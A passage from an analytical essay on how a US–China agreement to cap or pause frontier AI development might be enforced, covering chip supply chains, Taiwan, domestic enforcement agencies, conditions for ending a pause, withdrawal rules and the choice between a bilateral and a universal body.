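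China has fewer chips, which would make it harder to match a US breach, so it would also want penalties in other areas, such as tariffs or limits on access to minerals. Koremenos and her co-authors expected states to broaden an institution's scope when enforcement was difficult, because covering more issues gives members more to trade or withhold.

### Keeping other countries from overtaking

Scher and his co-authors estimate that if a US–China limit were not enforced worldwide, the next-closest country would catch up with the two leaders in perhaps a couple of years. They propose denying AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty. Members could buy and use chips under supervision, which would give countries a practical reason to join.

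Plan A relies more on rewards. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centers on their territory, access to the permitted AI systems and a share of the wealth those systems create. Astral Codex Ten calls these countries "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" and describes their inclusion as a nice gesture, arguing that no other country could do much with AI anyway.

The United States and China could not control the supply of chips without the cooperation of Taiwan's TSMC, the Dutch company ASML and the two or three companies that dominate the supply of specialized memory. If the agreement capped chip production, these firms would also lose sales, so their home countries would have good reason to ask for compensation.

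Taiwan is the most sensitive case, because China claims it and would object to any arrangement that treated it as a state. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher et al. suggest a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories. China might prefer this to Taiwan's membership, but would probably want a say in how the inspections worked.

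### Binding companies at home

Each government would have to make the agreement binding on its own companies. The 2025 draft would require every country to empower a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers, explain which work was illegal and punish violations. Scher and his co-authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so an agency could plausibly know where most of them work. If a government discovered an illegal training run by one of its companies, it would have to halt the run and report it.

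That duty to report would help the other side tell a company's breach from a government's. If Washington promptly exposed and punished an American company, China would have less reason to retaliate. But the agency would be policing its own country's most valuable companies for a rival's benefit, so it might be tempted to overlook violations. The draft would therefore also place American and Chinese auditors in the organizations that posed the greatest risk.

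American law would be an obstacle. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress would probably have to pass further legislation to restrict private training and research. Companies could demand compensation if the government took their chips, and researchers could argue that a ban on publication violated their freedom of speech. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. A similar clause in an AI law would give the United States a veto that it had agreed to give up.

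China's government could impose new rules more quickly, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether it enforced them. It too would need new law to cover systems that companies use only in-house.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the American president in Plan A proposes joint rules to China because analysts insist that regulating only American companies would give China a dangerous advantage. The United States could still begin with domestic reporting rules and inspections, which take little time, before either country slowed any training. China would then have some evidence that the American government could enforce a limit.

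One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies rather than make a deal that left them privately owned. Government ownership would make orders easier to enforce. It would also remove the distinction between a company's breach and a government's, and might give officials their own stake in winning the race. Ownership does not seem essential to control, since governments supervise privately owned nuclear power plants and slaughterhouses with resident inspectors.

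### What would end a pause?

A pause needs a condition for ending it, or the two governments will disagree about whether it has achieved its purpose. The 2025 draft has no expiry date. Its commentary suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have built a record over several years of solving problems in making AI follow human intentions, and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protection against misuse and a globally monitored project that could proceed carefully.

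These conditions are sensible but hard to measure. The United States might consider them met while China did not, especially if American companies were better placed to resume. Under the draft's consensus rule, either country could keep the restrictions in force indefinitely, and the other could only wait or withdraw.

Plan A treats an endless pause as dangerous in itself. Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons for ending the pause within a decade or two: political tensions may destroy the deal, a hidden project may make progress, and better technology may eventually let small laboratories train dangerous systems. The first reason is supported by the fates of New START and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left in 2018. But even a pause from 2035 to 2040 would last longer than the roughly 19 months after which cooperation becomes impossible in Gan's main example.

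A fixed end date would let both sides plan, but it would also encourage them to prepare to race as soon as it passed. The governments could instead raise the ceiling in small steps. After each step, they might test systems at the new level for a year and raise the ceiling again only if both were satisfied. Otherwise, it would stay where it was until the next review. This would not remove the disagreement over safety, but each decision would matter less than a single decision to end all restraint.

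Either government could still withdraw, but the draft would require 12 months' notice, twice the notice required by the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002. A departing country would also have to surrender or disable its large AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States and China would probably refuse, since a government that left to race ahead in AI would want to keep its chips.

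Scher and his co-authors mention ways to enforce this rule. Each side could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or chips could need regular approval from both governments to keep running. The two sides could also place important data centers in third countries, which could then seize them. All these measures would discourage a sudden exit, but a hacker or a hostile government might use a switch to shut down hospitals and banks that had come to depend on AI. Requiring regular approval only for the largest training clusters would be less dangerous.

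### Two states or all of them?

If every member had a veto, a two-state body could act much faster than a universal one. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposed change. Two members would both accept it 81% of the time, but 20 would all accept it only 12% of the time. A larger body could vote by majority, but the United States and China would be very unlikely to let a majority of other states set the limits on their own AI.

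The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of waiting for everyone to ratify. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries have done so, and it was still not in force 30 years after its adoption in 1996. The United States and China both signed it but never ratified it.

A universal body would have a stronger claim to represent the people whom AI might harm than one led by the United States and China. Under the 2025 draft, those two countries could amend the treaty for every member without the others' consent. Brazil or India might accept this in an emergency, but resentment would grow if the restrictions lasted for decades while the two countries kept the best AI systems the treaty allowed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty produced a similar grievance. In 2017, after the nuclear powers had kept their weapons for decades, 122 countries voted to adopt a separate treaty banning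 them.

The United States and China could keep control of their own caps and give other countries authority over other matters. A wider assembly might elect some of the inspectors, decide how to share access to permitted AI and hear complaints from countries harmed by the agreement. It would need to publish enough of the monitoring results for outsiders to judge whether the two countries were obeying their own rules. Members could also vote on any restriction that applied only to them. The United States and China would lose some freedom to make deals that harm other countries, but they could still tighten their own caps without waiting for the assembly.
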